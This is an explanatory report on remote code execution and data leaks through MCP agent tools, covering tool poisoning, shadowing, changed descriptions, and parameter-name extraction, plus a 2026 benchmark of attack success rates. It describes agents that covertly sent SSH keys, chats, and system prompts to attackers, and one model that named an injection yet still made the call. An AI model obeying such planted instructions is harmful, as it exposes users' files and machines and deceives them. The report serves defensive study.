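# Remote Code Execution Through AI Agent Tools

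## How an agent turns text into running code

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. After receiving a task, it chooses an action, reads the result, and repeats these steps until the task is finished. A language model by itself only produces text, so it acts through tools, which are software functions that do things like read a file, query a database or run a command. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and a few input values, and ordinary software then carries out the request on a computer.

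Remote code execution means that an outsider can run code of their choice on someone else's machine. It is among the worst results of a software flaw because the code can usually do whatever the hijacked program could do, such as read files, copy passwords, or install more software. Agents create a new way for this to happen because they read text from many sources, including some that strangers can write to, and turn text into actions. In 2025 and 2026, researchers found that this was possible in several widely used products, most of them built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that agents use to discover and call tools.

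### The protocol and its parts

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. Two of its engineers, David Soria Parra and Justin Spahr-Summers, had created it because every new data source needed its own custom connection to every AI product, a problem described in Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol*. Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) explain in *Systematization of Knowledge* that with M model providers and N data sources, developers have to write up to M × N connectors. With a shared protocol, each provider and each source implements the standard once, so the total falls to about M + N. For 10 providers and 50 sources, that is 60 pieces of software instead of 500.

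The first release included ready-made connectors for Google Drive, Slack, GitHub and several other systems, among them Git, the program most developers use to record every version of their files. In December 2025 Anthropic handed the protocol to the Agentic AI Foundation, a fund under the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) counted more than 10,000 active public servers by then, and listed ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Cursor and Visual Studio Code among the products that had adopted the standard. When the current version came out in July 2026, the maintainers reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of the main development kits (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Gaire and colleagues point out that, because the protocol is standardised, an attack that works against one implementation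 may work against many others.

An MCP setup has three parts. The host is the AI application the user sees, such as a code editor or a chat program. The server is a program that offers tools. The client is a component inside the host that maintains a connection to exactly one server. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* gives the example of Visual Studio Code, which creates one client when it connects to a server for Sentry, an error-tracking service, and another when it connects to a server for local files. "Framework" is a more general term for software that shows a model which tools are available and carries out its calls. In MCP, the host and its clients do this.

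In MCP, a server is often a program running on the user's own computer. The client launches this local server and exchanges messages with it over the program's standard input and output, as Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) describes. A remote server runs on its operator's machines, and clients reach it over the web.

Local and remote servers run with very different privileges. A local server has the same privileges as the client that launched it, according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices*. These are usually the user's own privileges, so the server can open any document or key file that the user can, unless someone has restricted it. It also gets its passwords and access tokens from its environment on that computer. A remote server runs with its operator's privileges on the operator's machines, and its access to a user's data depends on the token that the client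 presents. Outside code in a local server therefore endangers the user's computer, while in a remote server it endangers the operator and possibly all of the operator's customers. Gaire and colleagues cite a warning that people who use one word for both kinds of server misjudge which privileges are at stake.

### One harmless call, from start to finish

Suppose a developer wants to know why the deadline in a planning document has moved. The developer's editor is connected to a local server that can show a file's history. The server and its tool are invented, but the format follows the rules in Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026).

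Before anything else, the client sends the server a request for its list of tools. The reply contains a definition like this one, written in JSON, a plain-text notation for names and values:

```json
{
  "name": "file_history",
  "description": "Show recent changes to a file in the project, with dates, authors and notes.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "path":   { "type": "string", "description": "The file to look up" },
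      "limit":  { "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 50 },
      "detail": { "type": "string", "enum": ["short", "full"] }
    },
    "required": ["path"]
  }
}
```

The name identifies the tool. The tool description is an explanation, in ordinary language, of what the tool does and when the model should use it. The input schema lists the parameters, the named slots that a call can fill with values called arguments.

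The framework now places the tool definitions from every connected server in the model's context, the text the model processes before producing its next output. The context also includes the developer's question and the host's instructions. Although the framework treats the schema as a data structure, the model receives the whole definition as text, including the description of the `path` parameter.

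Having read the question and the definition, the model writes a tool call:

```json
{ "name": "file_history",
  "arguments": { "path": "notes/plan.txt", "limit": 5 } }
```

No file has been opened yet. The framework reads this output, finds which server offers `file_history`, and may show the developer the call and wait for approval. The Model Context Protocol rules for tools recommend that a human should always be able to refuse a call, but the word they use is "SHOULD", which in standards documents allows exceptions, so practice varies. A March 2026 post on the protocol's blog, Model Context Protocol (2026), observes that developers of autonomous agents tend to treat confirmations as friction and to rely on sandboxes, which are operating-system limits on what a process can reach.

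If nobody objects, the client passes the call to the server, which turns the text into action. The server's code takes the arguments out of the message, runs Git to print the last five changes to `notes/plan.txt`, and collects the output. It sends the output back as the result, and the framework adds it to the model's context. The model can then tell the developer that a colleague moved the deadline on Tuesday and left a note explaining why, or it can make another call.

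The notes in the file's history, the last addition to the context, are easy to overlook. They come from whoever changed the file, who may be a stranger if the project is public. The stranger's words are then in the model's context, formatted like everything else there.

### What the schema checks and what it leaves open

The Model Context Protocol requires ("MUST") servers to validate all tool inputs, and the schema can handle part of that validation. In the example, it can check that `path` is present and is a string, that `limit` is a whole number from 1 to 50, and that `detail` is one of two listed words. A schema can also require a string to match a pattern, such as only letters, digits, dots and slashes, and it can reject any field that it does not list. Since July 2026, tool schemas may use every keyword of the underlying standard, JSON Schema 2020-12, including those that make one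 field depend on another.

When the model writes "many" where a number belongs, the server can return an error describing the problem, and the model can retry with a corrected value. This works well for accidental mistakes.

Schema validation does much less to stop hostile values, because most values that matter for security are strings, and the type "string" allows nearly anything. In `file_history`, the phrase "a file in the project" appears only in the description. It may guide the model's choice, but no software checks the argument against it, so a path to the developer's private keys satisfies the schema as well as `notes/plan.txt` does. A tool that fetches web pages may accept an address as a string without specifying which hosts are allowed, so a machine on the company's internal network is as valid under the schema as a public site. If a tool's only parameter is a command to run,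 every command is valid input.

Tighter patterns help, up to a point. A pattern checks only the characters of a value, but where a path leads also depends on the disk, since a harmless-looking name can be a link to another folder. Network names have the same weakness. The Model Context Protocol security guide warns that a domain can point to a safe address when a program checks it and to an internal one when the program connects. To check folders and hosts, the server's developer has to write code that looks at the real file system or the real connection.

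PortSwigger's *MCP server vulnerabilities* stresses that a remote server is a web interface and accepts requests from any client that can send them. Its operator therefore cannot count on a well-behaved AI application having filtered the arguments beforehand. A published schema restricts those arguments only if the server enforces it.

Tool definitions may also carry labels. A developer could mark `file_history` as read-only, and a host might then skip the confirmation. The protocol treats these labels as hints. According to the Model Context Protocol blog post, an untrusted server can declare a tool read-only and delete files anyway, so a guarantee has to come from network controls or a sandbox. A label may also be wrong by mistake if the developer overlooked something the underlying program can do.

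### Text that steers the model

Things can go wrong at three points on this path, and the earliest is the model's context. Prompt injection is text from an untrusted source that the model treats as an instruction. The attacker only needs to put text in something the agent will read, such as a web page, an email or a note in a file's history, and doesn't need access to the model or the application's code. Prompt injection works because language models follow instructions they find in content and, according to the Model Context Protocol blog post, cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from an attacker's.

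In the example, injected text can enter through the tool's result, which includes notes from other people, or through the tool definition. Security researchers call it tool poisoning when the injected text sits in a tool's description or input schema. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *MCP-38*, a catalogue of 38 threats to MCP systems, emphasise that the description is free text that the protocol does not validate and most monitoring systems do not show. The descriptions nested inside the schema are equally unconstrained.

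Timing makes this worse, because a tool's definition enters the context when the client lists the tools, before the model has called any of them. In *Jumping the line* (April 2025), the security firm Trail of Bits argued that a malicious server can therefore influence the model without any of its tools ever running, which bypasses a safeguard that asks for consent at each call. Tool definitions can also weaken the separation between servers. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) specifies that a server cannot read the whole conversation or see into other servers, but a hostile server can still act through another server if its text gets the model to call that server's tools.

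Reading the tool descriptions carefully at installation is not enough, because the list of tools may change over time. Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* notes that the operator of a remote server can rewrite a description at any time, without any action by the user. For a local server distributed as a package, the user has to install an update first, which gives them a chance to review the changes, though Schneider thinks few people do.

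### A value nobody checks

Once an argument reaches the server, a program processes it. Three classes of software flaw can occur at this step, all of which predate language models.

Many programs start other programs by composing a line of text and passing it to a shell, the software that interprets typed commands. Certain characters have special meanings in a shell, such as marking where one command ends and the next begins. Command injection happens when the shell treats part of the data in such a line as a command. If `file_history` pasted its `path` argument into a line for the shell, whoever controlled the path could add commands.

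A server can avoid the shell by starting Git directly and passing each value as a separate argument. This prevents command injection but still allows argument injection, in which a program reads a piece of data as one of its options. Programs like Git accept options, which change what they do, in the same list as file names, and recognise an option mainly by how it begins. The severity depends on the program, because some options only change the layout of the output, while others write files or start other programs.

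Path traversal is a flaw that lets a file path take a tool outside the folder it is meant to stay in. A path can contain steps up to a parent folder, so a server that just adds the path it receives to the project folder's name may end up far outside that folder. Path traversal on its own usually exposes or damages files, but a file written in the right place can later run as code.

None of these flaws requires anyone to manipulate the model. A model can produce a bad path by mistake, and on a remote server an attacker can often send the argument directly. Servers can also send hostile values to clients. Shen and colleagues describe CVE-2025-6514 (a CVE is a public number for one known software flaw) in mcp-remote, a package that helps clients connect to remote servers. A malicious server could supply a manipulated web address during login and so run commands on the user's machine. Shen and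 colleagues put the number of affected developer environments in the hundreds of thousands.

### Access that makes the result serious

What an injected instruction or an unchecked value can do depends on the rights of the program that acts on it. Security engineers call a program a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority gets it to misuse that authority. The program carries out a request it is allowed to carry out and cannot detect that the request comes from the wrong person, so it need not be malicious or even broken in the usual sense.

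Agents fit this description at two levels. The model acts for the user, with the user's tools, on the basis of text that may come from somebody else. The server then acts on the model's call, and an MCP request does not inherently carry information about which user started it, as Christian Schneider points out. By the time Git starts, nothing in the arguments shows whether the path came from the developer's question or from a stranger's note. (The official Model Context Protocol guide uses "confused deputy" more narrowly, for a server that logs in to an outside service on behalf of many clients and lets an attacker exploit a permission that a user gave earlier. The cases in this field mostly involve the broader sense.)

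The "remote" in remote code execution describes the attacker, and the server itself may be local. A local server that accepts no network connections can still run an outsider's code, because the outsider's text arrives through the agent, in a downloaded project or a web page. The code then runs with the local server's rights, which by default are the user's.

Some tools let an attacker run code even when the tool itself has no flaw. Many coding agents have a tool for running commands, so the attacker needs only a successful prompt injection, which makes the model pass the attacker's command to the tool as a valid argument. The overview of the Model Context Protocol specification warns that tools in general "represent arbitrary code execution" and states that the protocol itself cannot enforce its security principles, which leaves enforcement to the people who build hosts and servers.

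Access also adds up across tools. Users routinely combine tools from several servers in one session, so the risk depends on the whole session, according to the Model Context Protocol blog post. A tool that searches email is fairly harmless alongside a calculator but much riskier alongside a tool that can send data to any address. The risk from `file_history` likewise depends on what its server can reach. If the server can read only one project folder and has no network connection, an attacker gains little from a hostile path. A local server that runs with all of the developer's access falls far short of the principle of least privilege, which gives each component only the access its current task needs.

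## Invariant Labs' poisoned tool description, April 2025

The term "tool poisoning" comes from Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (2025). The company, which develops security software for agents, published it on 1 April 2025 with two demonstrations in Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. In both, the attacker controlled an MCP server that the user had connected to the editor, and the server offered a tool that seemed only to add numbers.

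### The tool that added numbers

The tool's code did return the sum of two numbers, but its schema had a third parameter, for text, that the addition did not need. The description began with an ordinary sentence about adding, followed by instructions for the model to read private files on the user's computer, put their contents into the third parameter, and not mention this to the user.

When the user asked Cursor's agent to add two numbers, it followed these instructions. It opened Cursor's settings file for MCP servers, which often includes passwords for other services, and a private SSH key, a file that lets its holder log in to other computers. It then sent their contents to the attacker's server as an argument, along with the two numbers.

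The attack worked because the model acted on the server author's text as if it came from the user. None of the software involved had a flaw like command injection. Cursor's agent had permission to read files, the extra argument was a string, as the schema required, and the server received a well-formed call. Invariant Labs also listed Anthropic, OpenAI and the automation company Zapier as susceptible, but all the experiments it reported were in Cursor.

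Embrace The Red's *MCP*, a security blog post, shows that Anthropic's chat application Claude Desktop puts tool definitions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a host places before the conversation. The blogger got the model to reproduce part of this prompt, and it contained the names, descriptions and parameters of the connected tools. An attacker who writes a tool description is therefore writing part of the system prompt.

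A model can't ignore all instructions in tool descriptions, because legitimate descriptions contain them too. A developer may specify a date format, or ask the model to call one tool before another. Tenable's *MCP Prompt Injection* describes a tool designed to be called before every other tool so that it could log all calls. An attacker could use the same technique to spy on the user.

### What the user could see

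Cursor asked for confirmation before it ran the adding tool. The dialog showed a short summary with the tool's name, and even the expanded view left out part of the input, so the user had to approve the call without seeing that it would send the SSH key.

Willison (2025), in *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems*, argued that clients should show users the tool descriptions. This would have exposed Invariant's adding tool to anyone who read its description. However, Embrace The Red hid instructions in a description with special characters that models can read but screens do not show. The description looked normal in Claude Desktop, yet the model called a different tool before the one the user had asked for.

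Claude Desktop asked for permission before each tool call, except those to Anthropic's built-in tools, and the blog's author thought this made large-scale attacks much harder. The author had reported the hidden characters to Anthropic over 14 months earlier, and the company did not consider them a security vulnerability.

### Changing what another tool does

In the second demonstration, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to two servers. A legitimate server provided a tool for sending email. The attacker's server again provided a tool for adding numbers, but this time the tool's description contained a false rule about how the email tool worked. When the user asked the agent to send an email, the agent addressed it to the attacker, even if the user had named a different recipient.

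The model never had to call the adding tool, because the tool definitions from all connected servers share one context. A sentence about email in the adding tool's description can affect the model's next email, just as one in the email tool's own description can. Invariant Labs calls this "shadowing".

The legitimate server was a confused deputy in the broad sense, because it received a valid request and could not detect the problem. The session log listed only a call to a trusted tool, and the only visible trace of the attack was the recipient's address in the call's arguments.

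Willison pointed out that this weakness arises whenever a model with tools reads text from an untrusted source, not only with MCP. MCP makes this situation common because users can combine servers from unrelated authors.

### Parameter names and the rest of the schema

Once a model has chosen a tool, it has to find a value for each parameter, and the parameter's name and description are its most specific guidance. These usually help the model choose a suitable value. In the `file_history` example, the parameter `limit` has no description, but a model can infer from the name that it should supply a small number. The same kind of inference can harm the user if a parameter's name refers to something private.

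Pearcy (2025), in *Exploiting MCP Tool Parameters*, a report from the AI security company HiddenLayer, tested this in Claude Desktop with the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tool was once more an adding tool. Pearcy gave it an extra parameter whose name referred to the information wanted, without any instruction in the description. Depending on the name, the model filled in:

- the list of tools on all connected servers
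- the inputs and outputs of earlier calls in the session, including calls to other servers
- the conversation so far
- the model's reasoning
- the complete system prompt.

A few lines in the tool's code were then enough to send the values to an outside address.

A model might invent such values, so Pearcy checked some of them. The system prompt closely matched versions others had published, with a few differences, and the reasoning was very similar to what the application displayed. Pearcy reports that the client responded inconsistently and that finding the right names took persistence.

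Two weeks later, McCauley, Kan and Bonner (2025), in *Beyond MCP*, found the same behaviour outside the protocol. They typed definitions of non-existent tools into the user's message and asked the model to call them. Models from OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek revealed their system prompts, as did the Claude and ChatGPT desktop applications and Cursor. GPT-4o wrote out the call with the system prompt in it but did not attempt to make the call, so blocking calls to unknown tools did not prevent the leak. The tests are good evidence that models in general fill in parameters this way, but weaker evidence of danger to an ordinary user, because the person typing the message was also the attacker.

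In *Poison everywhere*, Kosman (2025), working for the security company CyberArk, tested the remaining parts of the schema. Kosman modified the software that generates tool definitions, placed instructions in one part at a time, and observed how Cursor responded.

| Where the instruction was | What happened in Cursor |
|---|---|
| The parameter's type | Cursor rejected the schema as invalid |
| The list of required parameters | The model tried to comply, but Cursor rejected the argument as unknown |
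| An extra field that the tool did not need | The model followed the instruction |
| The parameter's name | The model followed the instruction |

In the first two tests, Cursor's validation code stopped the attack. In the second, the model had already acted on the instruction before the code caught the result. Kosman noted that the protocol did not require such strict validation, so another client might have let the attack through.

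Kosman recommends that clients accept only known schema structures and parameters, which would have blocked the extra field. Parameter names are harder to check, because developers need to choose their own and someone has to judge whether each name makes sense for its tool. Pearcy suggests that clients refuse to run tools with parameters that the code never uses. A client connected to a remote server can't apply this rule, because it receives the schema but not the code. An attacker could also evade the rule by making the code use the parameter in some trivial way.

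### From steering to running code

In the demonstrations so far, the attacker obtained data or redirected a message. If a tool description can change the recipient of an email, it can also change the command that the model passes to a shell tool, resulting in remote code execution.

Trail of Bits demonstrated this in *Jumping the line*. The malicious tool's description contained an instruction to add a certain command to every shell command, with a made-up technical reason for doing so. When the user asked for something that required the shell, the agent ran the combined command through another tool. The added command changed the permissions on the user's home folder so that every account on the computer could read and alter its files. According to Trail of Bits, the clients and models it tested, including Claude Desktop, followed the instruction.

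A confirmation dialog is a weak defence here. Some editors let users turn on automatic execution, so commands run before anyone sees them. Trail of Bits also argues that people tend to consult an AI model about things they don't know well, which makes it hard for them to spot a harmful addition to an otherwise sensible command.

Most other public demonstrations of poisoned definitions did not run code. The first two from Invariant Labs leaked files and emails. Trail of Bits' *How MCP servers can steal your conversation history* (2025) presents a tool description that made the model forward the whole conversation once the user typed a common phrase. Pearcy used parameter names to extract information, and Kosman used schema fields.

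In one test, Pearcy changed the adding tool's description so that the model would write a file if the user declined the addition. The user declined, and the model created a harmless file with a tool from another server. Claude Desktop did not ask for consent to that second call. The test shows that refusing a call leaves the text that prompted it in the model's context. The US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), cites this report for the statement that attackers could "run arbitrary commands", but the report documents only leaks and one written file.

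A malicious local server is already a program running on the user's computer, so it can run code without a poisoned description. Praetorian's *MCP Server Security* describes a server that posed as an assistant for analysing conversations. The agent fetched messages from the workplace chat service Slack and passed them to this server, which found a command hidden in one of them and ran it, opening the calculator application. Because the server's own code ran the command, the attack was closer to ordinary malware than to the Trail of Bits case. Tool poisoning matters most for remote servers and sandboxed local ones, because it lets them act through other tools that have more access to the user's machine than they do.

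These demonstrations show that such attacks can work, but not how often. A 2026 test measured success rates across 12 frameworks and 18 models.

### A description that changed after approval

On 7 April 2025, six days after its first notification, Invariant Labs published *WhatsApp MCP Exploited* (2025). The agent in this demonstration had access to a legitimate WhatsApp server that could list chats and send messages. The user had also connected a server whose only tool returned a random fact of the day.

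The second server's fact-of-the-day tool had a short, harmless description at installation, and the user approved it. When the server started a second time, it supplied a different description containing false rules about sending WhatsApp messages. The next time the user sent a message, the agent addressed it to the attacker's number and attached the chat history it had loaded earlier, without ever calling that tool.

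Cursor displayed a confirmation dialog for the message, but the dialog was misleading. It showed the recipient only as a phone number, which few people who rely on their contact list would recognise as wrong. The message looked like a short greeting because the stolen history was outside the visible part of the text field and Cursor hid the scrollbar.

WhatsApp's encryption offered no protection because the agent read and sent messages as the user. According to Invariant Labs, isolating the malicious server would not have helped either. That server only supplied text, and a legitimate server carried out the harmful action.

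On 9 April the company added a variant that needed no malicious server. The attacker sent the user a WhatsApp message containing instructions, and the agent leaked the user's contacts after reading it. This attack was somewhat harder, and the text had to be adapted to the format of the chat list. The researchers suspected that model developers train models to give tool results less authority than tool descriptions, and that results are less prominent in the context. If they are right, a poisoned description is more dangerous than the same text in a tool's result.

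Changing the description worked because the user had approved an earlier version, which the client later replaced. Claude Desktop, for example, starts its local servers and fetches their tool definitions every time it launches, as Embrace The Red explains. Some clients showed the description at installation but did not alert users when it changed. In May 2026, the NSA found that an approved server's capabilities or data access could still often change without a new approval.

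Microsoft described the same pattern in June 2026 with an example from a finance department. An outside supplier changes the description of a tool that checks bank details but leaves its name and visible summary as they were. When an analyst asks a routine question about a vendor, the agent attaches a summary of 30 unpaid invoices to its request to the supplier. The analyst receives a plausible answer, and each step is within the agent's normal permissions. Microsoft wrote that the example reflects techniques observed in 2026 against a growing range of business agents. It did not identify any affected organisation, so outsiders can't tell how closely the example follows a real incident.

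The current version of the protocol, from July 2026, helps clients keep their tool lists up to date. Clients can subscribe to notifications of changes, and each list comes with a hint about how long to keep it, which Model Context Protocol presents as a way to avoid needless requests. A client with an up-to-date list may still pass a new description to the model without asking the user.

A related flaw in Cursor led directly to code execution. A project folder can contain a configuration file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, report that Cursor asked for approval the first time it saw an entry and then tied that approval to the entry's name. Anyone who could edit a shared project could therefore replace the command after a colleague had approved it. Cursor then ran the new command without asking again each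 time the colleague opened the project, so the attack did not require deceiving a model. The researchers, who work for the security company Check Point, reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. They confirmed that Cursor now asks for approval again after any change to an entry, even an added space.

### What a stored hash would catch

Cursor's fix ties approval to an entry's content, and a client can do the same for tool definitions. When the user approves a definition, the client stores its hash, a short value calculated from the data that in practice changes whenever the data does. The client recalculates the hash each time the server sends its list of tools, and a different value means the definition has changed. The hash has to cover the whole definition, because Kosman's results show that a parameter name can be as harmful as a description.

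Invariant Labs recommended checking the hash before executing a tool. In its own WhatsApp demonstration, the altered tool never ran, so a check at that point may be too late. To prevent that attack, the client has to compare the hashes before it gives the new definition to the model.

Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) introduced a program that makes the comparison at this earlier point. It sits between the client and the server and saves a copy of the approved definitions. The copy serves the same purpose as a hash and also lets the user see the old text. The program passes none of a new server's tool descriptions to the AI application until the user has reviewed the server. It also makes certain hidden control characters visible during the review. If a description or parameter changes later, the program withholds that tool, and if the server's general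 instructions change, it blocks the whole server. The program works with existing clients and servers, whereas a rival proposal, the Extended Tool Definition Interface, relies on digital signatures and would require both client and server developers to change their software.

This kind of hash comparison would have stopped the WhatsApp attack on the server's second launch. It would not have stopped the original adding tool, whose description was malicious from the start, unless the user had noticed the instructions during the first review. If the user missed them and approved the tool, the hash would match on every later check because the definition had not changed.

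A server can also act maliciously without changing its tool definitions. Kosman built a calculator with a clean description that returned a false error message, with an instruction to provide the user's private key before it would continue. The model fetched the key with another tool and tried again. Hashing the definition can't detect this, because the instruction arrives in the tool's result.

Finally, a hash shows that a definition has changed but not whether the change is harmful, so somebody has to read the new text. Microsoft advises companies to review changes to the descriptions of critical tools as they would changes to a system prompt. Some suppliers update their servers often, and Trail of Bits expects users who face frequent alerts to miss signs of an attack or turn the protection off. It recommends that an organisation's security engineers review changes to such servers centrally.

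## A 2026 test of poisoned descriptions in 12 frameworks and 18 models

In *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, Shaikh and Montaruli (2026) of the software-monitoring company Dynatrace measured how often poisoned tool descriptions work. They ran 45 attack scenarios in 12 frameworks with 18 models, a total of 9,720 combinations. The attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the runs that produced a verdict.

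The main question was whether frameworks add any protection, for example by inspecting or withholding a description before the model sees it. Earlier benchmarks tested each agent as a single unit, so their results didn't show whether a good result came from the model or from the software around it.

### The set-up

Each run connected an agent to two MCP servers. The benign server offered five tools, three for working with files and two for making web requests. The malicious server supplied the attacker's text, which was in a tool description in 26 of the 45 scenarios. A shared folder contained a file with a made-up secret. The researchers also ran a mock attacker web server that logged every request it received. A simulated user then sent the agent one ordinary request, with no follow-up.

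The frameworks all had more than 500,000 monthly downloads. One of the twelve was a baseline that used OpenAI's programming interface directly, without a framework. The researchers got a verdict for 9,215 runs, and the rest were lost to errors or unsupported combinations.

When the researchers repeated the whole test, the overall rate changed by only 0.1 percentage points, and 93.5% of the combinations had the same outcome. They also checked 1,259 transcripts by hand.

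### What counted as a success

Two detectors decided whether an attack had succeeded. One examined the tool calls that the framework had carried out, looking for the address of the researchers' web server, the secret, or access to the planted file. The other searched the web server's log for requests that arrived during the run. A match from either was enough, and the researchers sorted the 2,113 successes by the strength of the evidence:

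| Evidence | Runs | Share of successes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent carried out a call the attacker wanted, but nothing reached the web server | 1,371 | 64.9% |
| A request reached the web server without the secret | 487 | 23.0% |
| The secret reached the web server | 255 | 12.1% |

In 1,067 of the 1,371 runs in the first row, the agent called a tool on the malicious server. That tool only recorded the call and returned a dummy answer. A real attacker would have received the arguments, but a call counted even if it contained only the web address and no secret. In another 290 runs, the agent read the planted file but didn't send anything anywhere.

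Shaikh and Montaruli say their benchmark improves on earlier ones by really executing tools, but a request left the agent in only about a third of the attacks they counted as successful. Across all 9,215 runs, the web server received a request in 8.1% and the secret in 2.8%. The headline figure of 22.9% is better understood as how often agents started to do what the attacker wanted.

These figures do not measure how often remote code execution occurs, because the honest server had no tool for running commands and the detectors checked only for leaks. Tool descriptions can also trigger shell commands, as Trail of Bits demonstrated in 2025, but models may refuse commands more or less often than file transfers.

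### From 0.4% to 49.7%, depending on the model

| Model | Company | Successful attacks / valid runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 2 / 465 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8 / 530 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Anthropic | 10 / 527 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 19 / 534 | 3.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Google | 22 / 534 | 4.1% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 44 / 354 | 12.4% |
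| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | 66 / 530 | 12.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Anthropic | 77 / 530 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 2 | Mistral | 114 / 527 | 21.6% |
| GLM-5 | Zhipu | 129 / 530 | 24.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Meta | 133 / 473 | 28.1% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | Alibaba | 159 / 533 | 29.8% |
| Ministral 3 14B | Mistral | 183 / 533 | 34.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI | 201 / 527 | 38.1% |
| Mistral Large 3 | Mistral | 233 / 533 | 43.7% |
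| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 233 / 529 | 44.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 235 / 533 | 44.1% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | Amazon | 245 / 493 | 49.7% |

Anthropic's three newest models in the test failed in less than 2% of runs, compared with 12 to 15% for its previous generation. Mistral's newer Large 3 failed twice as often as Large 2. Shaikh and Montaruli infer that a company's investment in alignment, the training that makes a model behave as intended, predicts resistance better than size or release date. This is plausible, but they did not measure that investment. They also used published attack techniques, so a model trained on similar attacks could do well in this test and still fail against a new one.

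A low attack success rate can also mean that a model uses tools too poorly to carry out an attacker's instructions. The researchers did not test whether each model could complete the same tasks without an attack, so their data cannot rule this out for DeepSeek-R1 or Gemma 3. There is direct evidence that Claude Opus 4.8 recognized attacks, because it produced 223 explicit refusals that cited the poisoned description. In some of Claude Fable 5's runs, the provider's content filter blocked the request before the model produced any output. The researchers excluded these runs as errors. The model's rate stays at 0.4% if the blocked runs count as resistance and rises to 13.5% if they count as successful attacks, which seems harsh.

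In 4 of Claude Sonnet 5's 10 failures, the model wrote that the text was a prompt injection and then made the call anyway. Four runs out of 527 are too few to say how common this is, but they show that a model can warn about an attack and still make the call. A user who reads the warning could easily assume that the model has stopped.

### What the frameworks contributed

Nine of the twelve frameworks had attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%. One of the nine was OpenAI's interface used without a framework, at 25.3%, so the other eight made no visible difference on average. Shaikh and Montaruli also read the frameworks' code and found that none of them checks a description's content before passing it to the model.

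The framework can matter a good deal for a particular model, but the effects largely cancel out across models. For a typical model, the best and worst of these nine frameworks were 10.2 percentage points apart, and for Llama 4 Maverick the gap was 36.5 points. The paper's abstract therefore goes too far in claiming that all observed resistance comes from the model. Another large test, *Safety Under Scaffolding*, found a similarly small average effect. According to Han (2026), in *Weighing the Envelope*, the software around the model explained only 0.5% of the variance across that test's 60,112 evaluations.

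AG2 had the lowest rate, 4.6%, and none of its runs sent a request to the web server. Models using AG2 still wrote the malicious calls, but the component that runs them rarely completed the outgoing request. The researchers advise against treating AG2 as secure, because connecting the tools differently would let the same calls through.

Pydantic AI came second lowest, at 16.6%, because it will not start when two servers offer tools with the same name. In 14 scenarios the malicious server reused a legitimate tool's name, and 250 runs ended with an error before the model was called. The researchers counted these runs as resistance. Without them, Pydantic AI's rate is 123 out of 492, or 25.0%, about the same as the others. The rule blocks attacks that reuse a tool's name, but the user gets an error instead of an answer, and the rule does not stop a poisoned tool with a unique name.

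Some other frameworks might have done better on these 14 scenarios if the researchers had used them unmodified. The connectors of LangChain, Google ADK, DSPy, smolagents and LlamaIndex fail or drop one tool when two tools have the same name. To get the test running, the researchers themselves merged the two tool lists and kept the malicious version.

The highest rate was 34.4%, in smolagents. In most frameworks the model fills in a structured call, but in smolagents it writes Python code that calls the tools as functions, with the tool descriptions as their documentation. The researchers think that this format bypasses safety training, which mostly used structured tool definitions. They did not test this explanation separately, and in a small pilot in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026), attacks did not succeed more often when the model wrote code than when it wrote structured calls. That pilot does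 not settle the question, because it used one agent and six tasks and placed the injected text in tool results instead of descriptions.

### The 51.9% for "parameter binding"

Shaikh and Montaruli grouped their scenarios into classes, and "parameter binding" had the highest success rate, at 51.9%. The main text of the paper does not define this term, but a table of attack classes links it to two outside references. One is CWE-88, the entry for argument injection in a standard catalogue of software weaknesses. Argument injection is a flaw in how a program reads its input, which is different from a model following a description. The other is the "Tool Poisoning" entry in OWASP's *MCP Top 10*, a draft list of risks from a security non-profit. That entry covers the whole subject of this test.

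The class had 208 valid runs. A single scenario tried in 12 frameworks with 18 models gives at most 216 runs, so the class's success rate almost certainly comes from one scenario. It shows that one particular text worked well, but it is weak evidence about a general category of attack. Instructions in Chinese or German that presented the leak as a compliance requirement were more successful, at 66.0%, but the results by class do not list them separately. The broad class "tool poisoning", with 26 scenarios, had a rate of 27.2%.

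At the other extreme, text disguised with special Unicode characters failed in all 209 runs. Embrace The Red had steered Claude Desktop with hidden characters in 2025, so models or their providers may now handle such text better, although this result also seems to rest on one scenario. The researchers did not fully test what a few of the class names describe. In the "dynamic registration" scenario, for example, the description mentioned dynamic registration, but the attack did not use it.

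### Older and newer benchmarks

*MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, August 2025) was the first large benchmark for tool poisoning. It tried 1,348 malicious test cases, written for 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools, on 20 model configurations. The average success rate was 36.5%, and the highest was 72.8%, for OpenAI's o1-mini. Changing the arguments of a call that the user wanted worked best, at 46.7%, perhaps because such a call still looks like what the user asked for. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases.

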